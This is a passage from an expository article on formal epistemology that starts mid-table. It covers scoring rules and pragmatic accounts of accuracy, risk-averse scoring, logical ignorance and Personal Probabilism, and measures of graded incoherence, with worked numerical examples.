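| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.101 | 0.451 |
| 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.000 | 10.399 |

Both rules are strictly proper, so an electrician with a credence of 0.95 expects to do worse under either by acting as if it were 0.999. But exaggerating this way raises expected loss by 0.0012 with even weights and by 0.40 with the new ones, over 300 times as much. The difference between 0.5 and 0.95 matters as much under the new weights as under the even ones.

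The logarithmic rule also gives more weight to extreme thresholds. The weight at threshold q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. Levinstein thinks this weighting is roughly right for the proposition that his house will burn down this year, since he would pay very different amounts for insurance with a credence of 0.01 than with one of 0.0001. It is only roughly right because he would act the same with a credence of one in a million as with one in ten million.

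The weights can also affect which evidence is worth gathering. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won. She can find out who was pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can try a source that has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 for the pitcher and 0.2 for the other source, so finding out about the pitcher is better. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalties are about 0.56 and 0.55, so the other source is better. She therefore needs some idea of the decisions her credence will guide before she chooses.

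Researchers use the same representation to evaluate software that makes probabilistic predictions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses it to make the evaluation reflect how serious different errors are. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the fact that the loss at each threshold depends only on which side of it the prediction falls. An evaluator can therefore estimate the average score without seeing the predicted probabilities, by asking only whether each one reaches a chosen threshold.

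### Why coherence has to come first

On this account, a measure of inaccuracy summarises the practical losses a person should expect before they know which decisions they will face. This makes accuracy arguments and pragmatic arguments look much less distinct. Levinstein agrees with Joyce and Pettigrew that accuracy is the only epistemic good, but disagrees with them about where its value comes from.

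The account might also seem to provide a new argument for coherence. Suppose the person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain expects decisions about both propositions, with even weights. By the formulas above, their average losses add up to 0.26 whether or not it rains, whereas someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would lose 0.25. This would be a practical disadvantage even if the person never met a clever bookmaker.

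Levinstein instead assumes from the start that the agent is coherent and maximises expected utility, because an incoherent agent would be vulnerable to Dutch books. The formulas depend on this assumption, since they suppose that a person acts exactly when their credence in the proposition is above the threshold. Hedden's rule for incoherent people, which weights each outcome by the person's credence in it, gives a different result. At threshold q, the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 compares 0.6 × q with 0.6 × (1 − q), and so acts whenever q is below 1/2. They make the same decisions as someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so their average loss is also 0.25.

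The disadvantage returns only if we assume that the person, when deciding about rain, considers their credence in rain and ignores their credence in no rain. The original Dutch book argument relies on the same assumption to set the price of a ticket. Anyone who accepts Hedden's objection to that argument can therefore make it here too, so Schervish's theorem gives no independent support for coherence. But it does give someone who already accepts coherence a reason to measure inaccuracy with a strictly proper rule, and some guidance about which one to use.

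Levinstein also assumes, for simplicity, that people place no direct value on having particular beliefs. In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that this excludes some common cases. A very sick person might take great comfort in a high credence that they will survive, however inaccurate it is. A scoring rule would capture only part of that credence's practical value because it would leave out the comfort.

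### Truths that no decision needs

Some accurate credences seem to have no practical value. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard imagine someone who is certain they will die in ten seconds and could spend that time forming an accurate credence about whether the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods is even. No decision will depend on that credence, so every threshold has zero weight and every credence gets zero penalty. The resulting scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper.

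Levinstein could reply that people are rarely certain that a credence will be useless, and even a remote possibility of using it gives the thresholds some weight. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think that people in such extreme situations can be certain. For a bounded reasoner, a weight of zero seems reasonable for most questions about sequoias, since time spent on them is taken from something else. But it means that practical value gives no reason to care about accuracy, or about a strictly proper measure of it, where nothing could ever depend on the answer.

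Joyce and Pettigrew hold the purely epistemic view that a credence closer to the truth is better as a belief, whether or not anyone acts on it. This view fits the ordinary judgement that the sick person's comforting credence is a bad belief even if it is good to have. Its defenders have more trouble explaining why one scoring rule is better than another. Pettigrew allows each person to adopt any continuous, strictly proper rule whose penalties add up across propositions.

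Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, argue that numerical scores are unjustified on the purely epistemic view. In ordinary decision theory, numerical utilities come from preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent the person as maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. The conditions include that the person can compare any two options and that their preferences never go round in a circle. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler deny that anyone can justify these conditions for accuracy without appealing to somebody's preferences.

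Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give an example with two true propositions, one from mechanics and one from genetics. Alison's credences in them are 0.4 and 0.6, Bill's are 0.6 and 0.4, and Carole's are 0.4 and 0.61. Carole is more accurate than Alison. If Alison and Bill were equally accurate, Carole would also have to be more accurate than Bill, but this is far from obvious, because Bill is still closer to the truth about mechanics. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that Alison's and Bill's accuracy can't be compared. The Brier score gives both of them 0.52 because it treats errors in the two fields as equally important, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider a judgement about something other than closeness to the truth.

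Counting the propositions on which one person is closer to the truth than another doesn't help either, because the comparisons can go in a circle. Suppose there are three true propositions, and the credences are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 for Alison, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for Bill, and 1/4, 3/4 and 3/8 for Carole. Bill beats Alison on two of the three, Carole beats Bill on two, and Alison beats Carole on two.

This criticism affects even the simplest accuracy argument. If it rains, someone with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain is closer to the truth about rain than someone with credence 0.5 in both, but further from the truth about no rain. The second person is more accurate overall only if we can weigh one error against the other. Equal weights are easier to defend for a proposition and its negation than for mechanics and genetics, but the argument for coherence is supposed to cover any list of propositions.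 A pragmatist can base the weights on the decisions the person expects to face.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think that the accuracy programme must either do without foundations or accept pragmatic ones, which would make it part of traditional decision theory. If their argument succeeds, it shows that numerical scores depend on what people care about, but not that people must care about accuracy for the sake of their other decisions. Someone can want to know how the universe began without expecting to use the answer, and their curiosity could give weight to propositions that no practical decision involves.

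### Money, utility and risk

So far the losses have been in units of utility, except in the ticket example, which assumed that utility is linear in money. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an investor pays an analyst

100 × [1 − (report − outcome)²]

for a forecast of whether a project will succeed, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst with a credence of 0.75 who reports it truthfully gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 brings in 75 for certain, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer that. Mild risk aversion is enough for a smaller distortion. If the analyst's utility is the square root of the payment, a report of 0.7 has a slightly higher expected utility than the truth, 8.94 compared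 with 8.92.

Liu and Saona prove that, for a standard family of risk-averse utility functions and reports strictly between 0 and 1, only two kinds of rule are proper at every degree of risk aversion. In one, the payments do not depend on the report. In the other, the analyst gets a higher fixed payment if the outcome they reported as more likely occurs, and a lower one if it doesn't. The second kind depends only on whether the report is above or below 1/2, so it cannot distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

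This problem affects scores in money, and Liu and Saona also show how to solve it when the degree of risk aversion is known. The investor chooses payments whose *utilities* form a proper rule, so honest reporting again maximises expected utility. The problem doesn't affect Levinstein's argument, because his losses are already in utility. But an outsider who knows only the sums of money at stake cannot tell which scoring rule summarises a person's practical interests.

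This solution does not work for some attitudes to risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, a person can value every dollar equally and still prefer a certain $5 to an even chance of $10, because they give extra weight to the worst outcome. They start from that outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by, for example, the square of its probability. If such a person has a credence of 0.75 and assesses it by the Brier score, they get a risk-weighted penalty of 0.5625 − 0.75² × 0.5, or about 0.28. A credence of 0.5 would give 0.25, so they regard 0.5 as a better credence than their own.

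Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a score that suits this person, which divides the Brier penalty by the larger of x and 1 − x. They also report Pettigrew's result that no single accuracy measure can be both strictly proper for people who maximise expected utility and even weakly proper for people like this one. If both attitudes are rational, the right measure of accuracy depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as on the decisions they expect.

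Under the new score, declining free, relevant evidence can be the better choice. A person who maximises expected utility and uses a strictly proper rule, by contrast, always expects such evidence to make them more accurate. Suppose Buchak's person has a credence of 0.65 in some claim and could look at evidence that would move it to either 0.7 or 0.6. Their risk-weighted penalty is 0.455 if they decline to look and 0.470 if they look, because they give so much weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead them.

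## A logical connection the reasoner has not noticed

A friend writes a whole number from 1 to 14 on a card and lays it face down. Emma has a credence of 0.3 in A, "the number is divisible by 3", 0.2 in B, "the number is divisible by 5", and 0.1 in C, "the number shares a factor greater than 1 with 15". She understands each claim but has never thought about how they are related. C is equivalent to "A or B", because 15 is 3 × 5, so a coherent person would be at least as confident in C as in A. The question is whether Emma is irrational before she notices this connection. The case takes its structure from Pettigrew (2020), *Logical ignorance and logical learning*.

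### Which worlds count

By the standard versions of both arguments she is, because they consider only logically possible worlds, and C is true in every such world where A is true. Ian Hacking questioned this choice of worlds in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He started from Savage's problem about the remote digit of pi and pointed out that it is one of several such problems. Sometimes there is a method for working out what follows from what, but using it would take too many resources. Sometimes nobody has a method, or other people have one that the decision-maker cannot access.

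In both the accuracy-based and the pragmatic arguments, an option is irrational if some alternative is better in every world of a certain set. Hacking proposed using the personally possible worlds, meaning those that the person has not yet ruled out by evidence or by thinking. Pettigrew defends this choice by arguing that two other sets would be too strict. If the set contained only the actual world, everyone who bought a losing lottery ticket would be irrational. If it contained every world that could really have existed, someone who had never heard that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man would be irrational to bet that only one of them was a protégé of Ella Baker. That bet loses in every such world, but the person has no way of seeing this. Pettigrew thinks that rationality means doing one's best with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective, so only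 the worlds that the person still considers open should count.

Some of these worlds are logically impossible, but the arguments require only that each world make each of the person's claims either true or false.

### Two discoveries about the card

Three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, or worlds, and at first Emma has ruled out none of them. We can picture her credences in the three claims as a point in a cube whose corners are the eight worlds. Every point in the cube is a weighted average of the corners, so no credences between 0 and 1 are open to criticism by the theorems about bets and accuracy.

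The table shows what happens if Emma buys a ticket on A for 0.30 and sells one on C for 0.10. It also compares her credences with credences of 0.2 in all three claims.

| A | B | C | Emma rules this out on seeing that | Result of the two bets | Brier score of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Brier score of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | A and B are incompatible | −0.20 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
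| true | true | false | C is "A or B" | +0.80 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| true | false | true | – | −0.20 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| true | false | false | C is "A or B" | +0.80 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| false | true | true | – | −1.20 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| false | true | false | C is "A or B" | −0.20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| false | false | true | C is "A or B" | −1.20 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| false | false | false | – | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

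While Emma considers all eight worlds possible, the bets make money in the two worlds where A is true and C is false, and her credences are more accurate than credences of 0.2 in those two worlds. When she notices that C is "A or B", she rules out those two worlds and two others. In the remaining four, she always loses at least 0.20 on the bets, and credences of 0.2 are always more accurate than hers, so her original credences are now irrational by both arguments.

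Which credences can she have instead? Let p be the weight on the world where A and B are both true, q the weight on the one where only A is, and r the weight on the one where only B is. Then

credence in A = p + q

credence in B = p + r

credence in C = p + q + r

Her credence in C exceeds her credence in A by r and her credence in B by q, and is less than their sum by p. Since these weights cannot be negative, her credence in C must be at least the larger of the other two and at most their sum.

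Emma then realises that the smallest positive number divisible by both 3 and 5 is 15, which is too big to be on the card. A and B are therefore incompatible, so p is 0 and her credence in C must equal the sum of her credences in A and B. She has learned nothing new about the card itself, but credences of 0.2 in all three claims, which were acceptable before, now expose her to a sure loss. She would buy tickets on A and B for 0.40 in total and sell one on C for 0.20, and the payouts would always cancel out.

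Pettigrew's general norm, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth-value assignments in their personally possible worlds. Both arguments lead to this norm because the two theorems hold for any set of worlds, logically possible or not. If the set contains exactly the logically possible worlds, the norm is ordinary coherence. Otherwise, it requires certainty about a logical truth only from people who have ruled out every world in which that truth is false.

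### Learning that a theory explains a known fact

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Daniel Garber used a similar idea to explain how logical discoveries affect confidence in scientific theories. He was responding to a problem raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported his new equations for gravity by showing that they explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Einstein was already certain of the anomaly, and conditionalizing on something certain changes nothing. The problem is to explain how the anomaly could have made him more confident in his equations.

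Garber answers that Einstein's confidence rose when he discovered that the equations *entail* the anomaly. A coherent person would have known this as soon as they understood the equations. Garber therefore treats "H entails E" as a separate claim and ignores its internal structure, so that a person can be unsure of it. He requires only that someone who supposes both H and "H entails E" be certain of E. He proved that credences can meet this requirement and obey the laws of probability while every such claim gets a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except claims that a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0.

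For example, suppose a physicist is certain of the anomaly E and has these credences:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The physicist's credence in H is 0.3. When they learn that H entails E, they conditionalize on that claim, and their credence in H rises to 0.5. This is their prior credence that H is true and entails E (0.2), divided by their prior credence that H entails E (0.4). Pettigrew points out that the entailment has to be treated as a separate claim. If the physicist merely ruled out the world in which H is true and E is false, their credences would not change, because that world already had a credence of 0.

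The same discovery can make the theory less credible if the credences are different. If those in the top row are 0.1 and 0.2, and those in the bottom row are 0.3 and 0.4, the credence in H falls from 0.3 to 0.25. Garber shows that logical learning can support a theory, but does not show when it should. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, offered more general solutions, which also cover theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no approach of Garber's kind can solve the problem.

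### The bookie who has computed the digit

Suppose a remote digit of pi is a 7, and someone who has not computed it gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 1/10. They have ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit, so they satisfy Personal Probabilism. A bookie who has computed the digit buys a ticket from them for 0.10 that pays 1 if the digit is 7, and collects 1. The bookie can repeat this with other digits of pi and win every time.

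By the standard definition, this single bet is a Dutch book because it loses in every logically possible world. But someone who has peeked at Emma's card can also win every time, even against a coherent opponent, and nobody would call that opponent irrational. Losing to a better-informed bookie is therefore not enough to show irrationality, so the betting argument needs a rule about what the bookie may know.

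The natural rule is that the bookie may use only what the person has already observed or worked out. Under this rule, the bookie can be certain of a profit only if the person would lose money on the bets in every world they have left open. The rule limits the betting argument in the same way that the choice of worlds limits the accuracy argument, which would otherwise imply that the person is irrational for not being certain of "7".

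The rule must restrict the bookie's reasoning as well as the bookie's evidence, because a bookie who knows no more about pi than the person does, but has a faster computer, will find the digit first. One option is to let the bookie use only theorems that the person has already proved. Another, which logical induction adopts, is to limit the traders' computing power.

A bet on a mathematical claim pays out only once the claim is settled, so the accuracy and pragmatic arguments can lead to different conclusions. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that P equals NP, 0.3 that it does not, and 1 that one or the other is true. To exploit them, a bookie sells them a ticket on "one or the other" for 1 and buys a ticket from them on each side for 0.60 in total. Each ticket pays 1 if it wins. The first pays out at once because it is on a logical truth. If someone settles the question, the person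 has to pay the bookie 1 and loses 0.40 overall. If nobody ever does, they gain 0.60. They therefore do not face a sure loss as long as they think the question may stay open forever.

If the two credences were 0.6 each, the person would still be sure to lose, because they would pay 1.20 for the two tickets and at most one would ever pay out. With bets that may never settle, the betting argument rules out credences that add up to more than 1, but not credences that add up to less. The accuracy argument rules out both if every open world makes exactly one side true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are then closer to the truth than 0.3 and 0.3, whether or not anyone ever finds a proof.

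### Could anyone break the norm?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, worries that norms like this one are empty. He targets Robbie Williams's version, in which the relevant worlds are those that, for the person, might be actual. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain, 0.5 in snow and only 0.75 in "rain or snow". This looks like a mistake if they think that rain and snow exclude each other. But we can always say that they think both might happen, and Dogramaci holds that we should never call a person irrational when we could avoid it by saying that they leave another possibility open. A logic student who has followed a proof perfectly and still doubts the theorem would be excused in the same way.

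Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims. Perhaps for every logical truth there is someone who may doubt it, but it doesn't follow that there is someone who may doubt every logical truth. Pettigrew has often taught and proved the principle that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out the worlds where it fails. If a mental slip left him with a credence of 0.5 in the principle, he would violate the norm.

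This works only if what a person has ruled out does not depend on their credences. Pettigrew can say that it doesn't, because the worlds in his account depend on the person's history of reasoning and observation, but he doesn't say how much reasoning it takes to rule out a world. Williams suggested to Dogramaci that accepting a logic might restrict a person's worlds to those the logic allows. But then someone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem even before it was proved, which is the problem the new norm was meant to solve.

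Dogramaci prefers norms based on what a person is in a position to know, restricted to claims that they are considering or ought to consider. For instance, a detective who is in a position to know that exactly one of the butler and the maid is guilty should have credences in the butler's guilt and the maid's guilt that add up to 1. Nobody is in a position to know a remote theorem without a proof, so these norms don't require certainty about it.

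### What the norm still demands

Personal Probabilism can also be too demanding. The doctor in the earlier example is certain that every patient has at least two of three genes but assigns each gene a credence of 0.6. No weighting of the cases the doctor has left open produces these credences, so they violate Personal Probabilism even if the doctor has never considered all three genes together.

Pettigrew discusses a related objection, that a claim might be true in all of a person's open worlds without the person realising it. He answers that this cannot happen, because a person rules out worlds only through their own thinking. That is plausible for three claims, but sudoku seems to be a counterexample. Someone who understands the rules and has read the clues is certain that the solution breaks none of them. Together, these certainties rule out every grid except one, so Personal Probabilism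 requires the person to be certain which digit goes in the middle square, even though they do not know.

If Pettigrew said that the person has not ruled out a grid until they have checked it, some grids that break the rules would still count as possible, and the person would not have to be certain of the rules. So the norm excuses people who have not noticed a logical connection, but not those who have noticed many connections and cannot work out what they imply together. The person with credences of 1/3 in the college example faces the same difficulty.

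### Whether the choice of worlds begs the question

Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, thinks that the freedom to choose the worlds undermines both the Dutch book and accuracy arguments. Their conclusions depend on what it means for a loss, or a gain in accuracy, to be "guaranteed". If it must happen in every metaphysically possible world, anyone who is less than certain that George Orwell is Eric Blair is irrational. If it need only happen in the worlds where the person has their actual credences, rational people must also be certain of their own credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a claim, but a credence of only 0.9 that this is their credence. They would sell for 0.90 a ticket that pays 1 if their credence in the claim is 0.5, and they would lose 0.10 in every world where they have their actual credences.

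Mahtani considers three ways to deal with these different readings. We could combine them, but almost everyone would count as irrational if one reading were enough, and perhaps nobody would if all were required. We could treat each reading as defining its own kind of irrationality, but then "irrational" would mean very little. Or we could pick one reading as correct. She thinks that in practice people pick the one on which those who already seem irrational count as irrational, and an argument that relies on this cannot persuade anyone who disagrees about who those people are. She concludes that neither argument can justify any norm.

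This is a strong objection to using the arguments to support logical omniscience, because someone who doubts omniscience has no reason to accept that only logically possible worlds count. It seems weaker against Personal Probabilism. Pettigrew appeals to intuitions about who is irrational, but these concern choices in general, such as buying a losing lottery ticket, and someone could share them without having a view about whether credences should add up.

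### When failing to think is irrational

If unnoticed connections are an excuse, it seems that a lazy person could stay rational by never thinking about logic. Pettigrew, following a suggestion of Hacking's, answers this objection with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose a person facing a decision can first get free information, and will conditionalize on it and then choose the best option by their new credences. The theorem says that they never expect to do worse by getting the information, because they can still choose whatever they would have chosen without it. If the information might change their choice, they expect to do strictly better.

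Thinking is not free, but the theorem tells us what to compare. A person ought to think further if

expected value of choosing after thinking − expected value of choosing now > cost of thinking

Suppose a logic exam asks whether Peirce's law, "((p → q) → p) → p", is a tautology. A correct answer earns 10 marks and a wrong one loses 10. A student with a credence of 0.6 that it is a tautology can answer "yes" immediately and expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 marks. Filling in a four-row truth table guarantees 10 marks. Unless avoiding that effort is worth at least 8 marks to the student, it is irrational to answer without drawing up the table.

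The same test gives a sensible answer to Savage's question about the cost of thinking. If the prize for naming a remote digit of pi is £1, a guess is worth 10p and knowing the digit is worth £1, so it is irrational to spend more than 90p on computing it. The result of the test also depends on a person's training. Pettigrew would be irrational to doubt a law of logic that he has derived a hundred times, but a first-year student might not be, because the derivation would take the student far more effort.

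Good's theorem also has an accuracy version. The student expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 from a credence of 0.6 and a penalty of 0 after completing the table. To compare this gain with the effort, we need to know how much accuracy is worth relative to effort. On Levinstein's view, the decisions the student expects to face would determine this, but on the purely epistemic view we would have to set it separately.

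Credences in a few claims don't determine how likely each possible world is. Before Emma notices the connection, her credences are compatible with any probability from 0.4 to 0.8 that C has the same truth value as "A or B". Pettigrew says that a person is definitely obliged to think further only if doing so is worthwhile under every assignment of probabilities to the worlds that fits their credences.

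The test requires too little checking from overconfident people. A student with credence 0.999 that a formula is a tautology expects to gain only 0.02 marks by checking, so almost any effort will seem too much, even if the formula is not a tautology and the credence was a wild guess. Personal Probabilism doesn't forbid that credence either. Applying the test also takes thought, since the person has to estimate what they would do after each possible result, so it is more useful for judging whether someone should have thought harder than as a procedure to follow before every decision.

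### Omniscience as an ideal

Pettigrew concludes that a reasoner for whom thinking uses no resources must be logically omniscient. It need not know every empirical fact, because gathering evidence would still use resources. The conclusion about logical omniscience depends on the accuracy version of Good's theorem, under which the reasoner should learn anything that might change its credences. Under the practical version, it must learn a logical truth only if the answer might change a decision, and most digits of pi may never affect one.

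Dogramaci denies that logical omniscience is an ideal of rationality. To be perfectly rational is to obey every norm of rationality, and he sees no reason to think that this would take unlimited memory or speed, because "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. Defenders of omniscience often point out that we criticise people for missing simple consequences. David Christensen's example is Kelly, who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but does not conclude that she is in danger. Dogramaci agrees that Kelly is irrational, but his explanation is that she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, while nobody has to be interested in every theorem.

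Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even a reasoner who never makes a logical mistake should sometimes doubt a logical truth. In the paper's example, Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, has written a flawless proof of a logical truth, L. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that was likely to impair her reasoning while she wrote it. The drug did not affect her, but she has no independent reason to think so, and ignoring the evidence would be dogmatic. So she should become less confident in L.

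Declan Smithies replies that an ideal reasoner would remain certain of L while admitting that the proof is probably flawed. Skipper objects that Dr. Smart would then have to believe that she was lucky to reach a true conclusion by a bad proof. If the same thing happened with a hundred proofs, she would have to believe in an incredible run of luck. Christensen suggests instead that ideals can conflict, and that Dr. Smart falls short of one whatever she does. Skipper answers that this does not tell her what to believe. If Christensen adds that she should give up her certainty about L, it is hard to see how his view differs from denying that omniscience is an ideal.

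The example is also a problem for Pettigrew's account of logical learning, in which a person's set of open worlds can only shrink. When Dr. Smart completed her proof, she ruled out the worlds where L is false, using a method that was in fact reliable. To lower her credence in L without violating Personal Probabilism, she would have to reopen some of those worlds.

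## Incoherence that can only be partly repaired

The doctor who is certain that every patient has at least two of three genes, but has a credence of only 0.6 in each, is incoherent even by the standard of Personal Probabilism. The doctor might notice and correct this mistake, but nobody can check all their opinions together, so most people will always be incoherent about something. The basic theorems don't distinguish between degrees of incoherence. Whether someone's credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.01 or 1.9, they face a sure loss, and some other set of credences is certain to be more accurate. The theorems therefore leave open whether a total of 1.01 is any better than 1.9, or whether only full coherence is worth having.

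### Sure loss in proportion to the stakes

The size of a sure loss is a poor measure of incoherence by itself, because an opponent can double the loss by doubling the stakes. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 1998) therefore divides the loss by the amount that one side puts up. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. They sell an opponent a ticket on each outcome for 0.20, and each ticket pays 1 if its outcome occurs. The person collects 0.40 and must pay out 1, so they are certain to lose 0.60. That is 150% of the 0.40 the opponent put up. The person put up 0.80 for each ticket (the payout of 1 less the price), or 1.60 in total, so they lose 37.5% of their own stake. A more neutral choice is to divide by the tickets' combined potential payout of 2, which gives 0.3.

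These measures can overlook part of a person's incoherence. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999) give an example with three alternatives, exactly one of which is true, and credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If the opponent sells the person tickets on the first two alternatives, the person pays 1.30 and gets back at most 1, so the opponent gains at least 0.30. The opponent must put up 0.70 to do this, so the profit is at least 43%. Selling all three tickets raises the sure gain to 0.50, but the opponent must then put up 1.50, and the profit falls to 33%. The best strategy therefore leaves out the credence of 0.2, and small changes to it don't affect the measure.

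Dividing by the total payout has the same weakness. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can lose 0.2 on payouts of 2, so they score 0.1. If they make the same mistake about an unrelated football match, they can lose 0.4 on payouts of 4 and still score 0.1, so they could completely repair their opinions about the match without improving their score. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, adopt Staffel's solution of limiting the payout on each ticket to 1 and counting the whole loss. By this measure, the mistake about rain scores 0.2 and the two mistakes together score 0.4.

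An incoherent person can also use such a measure to form new opinions without becoming more incoherent. Suppose someone has credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three runners in a race. An opponent can buy all three tickets for 0.80 and make a 25% profit. The person then needs a credence in "one of the first two runners will win". A result of Schervish and colleagues implies that any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves the opponent's best profit at 25%. A credence of 0.5 would raise it to 43%, because the opponent could buy a ticket on that claim and one on the third runner for 0.70 in total.

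### Distance from coherence

The other family of measures is based on how far a person would have to move their credences to make them coherent. We can add up the changes to the individual credences, take the straight-line distance, or count only the largest change. Each distance equals the largest sure loss under a particular limit on the stakes, where the stake is the payout on a ticket. The table gives the values for the mistake about rain alone and for the mistakes about rain and the match together.

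| Limit on the stakes | Matching distance | Rain only | Rain and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is at most 1 | Sum of the changes | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Their squares add up to at most 1 | Straight-line distance | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| They add up to at most 1 | Largest single change | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The match in the top row comes from *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015). No set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss, so a sure loss can only come from the gap between the person's prices and coherent ones. If each stake is at most 1, the loss cannot exceed the sum of those gaps. It is harder to show that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

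In the doctor's case, the bets that guarantee a loss are easy to find. The doctor buys a ticket on the hypothesis for 1 and sells half a ticket on each gene for 0.30 apiece, at a net cost of 0.10. If the hypothesis is true, the doctor collects 1 but pays out at least 1, because the patient has at least two of the genes. If it is false, the doctor collects nothing. Either way, the doctor loses at least 0.10. Lowering the credence in the hypothesis from 1 to 0.9, a total change of 0.1, is enough to make the doctor coherent.

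Computing any of these measures is at least as hard as checking for coherence, so they are better suited to judging a bounded reasoner from outside than to guiding one with many opinions.

### A path that improves accuracy and lowers sure loss

Reducing incoherence does not always improve accuracy. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, and Sam has credences of 0.2 and 0.7. Ruth's credences add up to 1.2 and Sam's to 0.9, so Ruth is more incoherent. But if it rains, Ruth is more accurate, because her Brier score is 0.10 and Sam's is 1.13, and lower scores are better.

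De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, showed that the two aims are nevertheless compatible. If a person moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, as measured by the scoring rule's own distance, every step makes them both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the truth is. The rule must be continuous, strictly proper and additive, as in the accuracy theorem, and also convex, which means that the penalty for an average of two credences is never more than the average of their penalties.

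The proof adds only one step to the accuracy theorem. By that theorem, the nearest coherent credences have a lower penalty than the original ones in every case. Because the penalty is convex, moving halfway to them gives a penalty no greater than the average of the original penalty and the lower one, and so less than the original. The same reasoning works for any other fraction of the way.

They later showed that a single path can both improve accuracy and lower the sure loss. Moving straight towards *any* coherent credences lowers the sure loss. Someone who has gone halfway pays prices halfway between their old ones and coherent ones, and since coherent prices never allow a sure loss, the sure loss shrinks by at least half. To improve accuracy in every case as well, the person must move towards the right coherent credences.

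The earlier example of heavy rain shows both effects. The person's credences are 0.95 in heavy rain and 0.55 in rain of any kind, and the nearest coherent pair is (0.75, 0.75). A bounded reasoner who stops halfway there, at (0.85, 0.65), still improves their Brier score, from 0.205 to 0.145 if it rains heavily, from 1.105 to 0.845 if it rains lightly, and from 1.205 to 1.145 if it stays dry. Their sure loss, with stakes of at most 1, also falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

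### Guaranteed accuracy left unclaimed

This result compares only credences on the same path, so we cannot use it to judge whether Sam is in any way better off than Ruth. We can compare them if we measure incoherence with the distance defined by the scoring rule. A person's degree of incoherence then equals the largest improvement in accuracy that switching to other credences is certain to bring. This is 0.02 for Ruth and 0.005 for Sam. In Ruth's case, switching to the nearest coherent pair, (0.8, 0.2), would lower her Brier score from 0.10 to 0.08 if it rains and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it doesn't.

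No other set of credences is certain to score more than 0.02 better than Ruth's. Someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 expects to score exactly 0.02 better than Ruth. If a rival set were certain to beat Ruth's by more than 0.02, this person would expect it to score better than their own. But the scoring rule is strictly proper, so they expect every other set to score worse than their own. The argument avoids assuming convexity, a disputed condition on measures of accuracy.

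To conclude that Sam is better off than Ruth, we need the further premise that it is better to pass up a smaller guaranteed improvement than a larger one. This has some appeal, since someone who turns down a free £90 seems to have made a worse mistake than someone who turns down a free £1, even if the former ends the day richer. But the premise establishes only that Sam is better off in one respect, which is how much improvement each of them passes up. Ruth could still be far more accurate.

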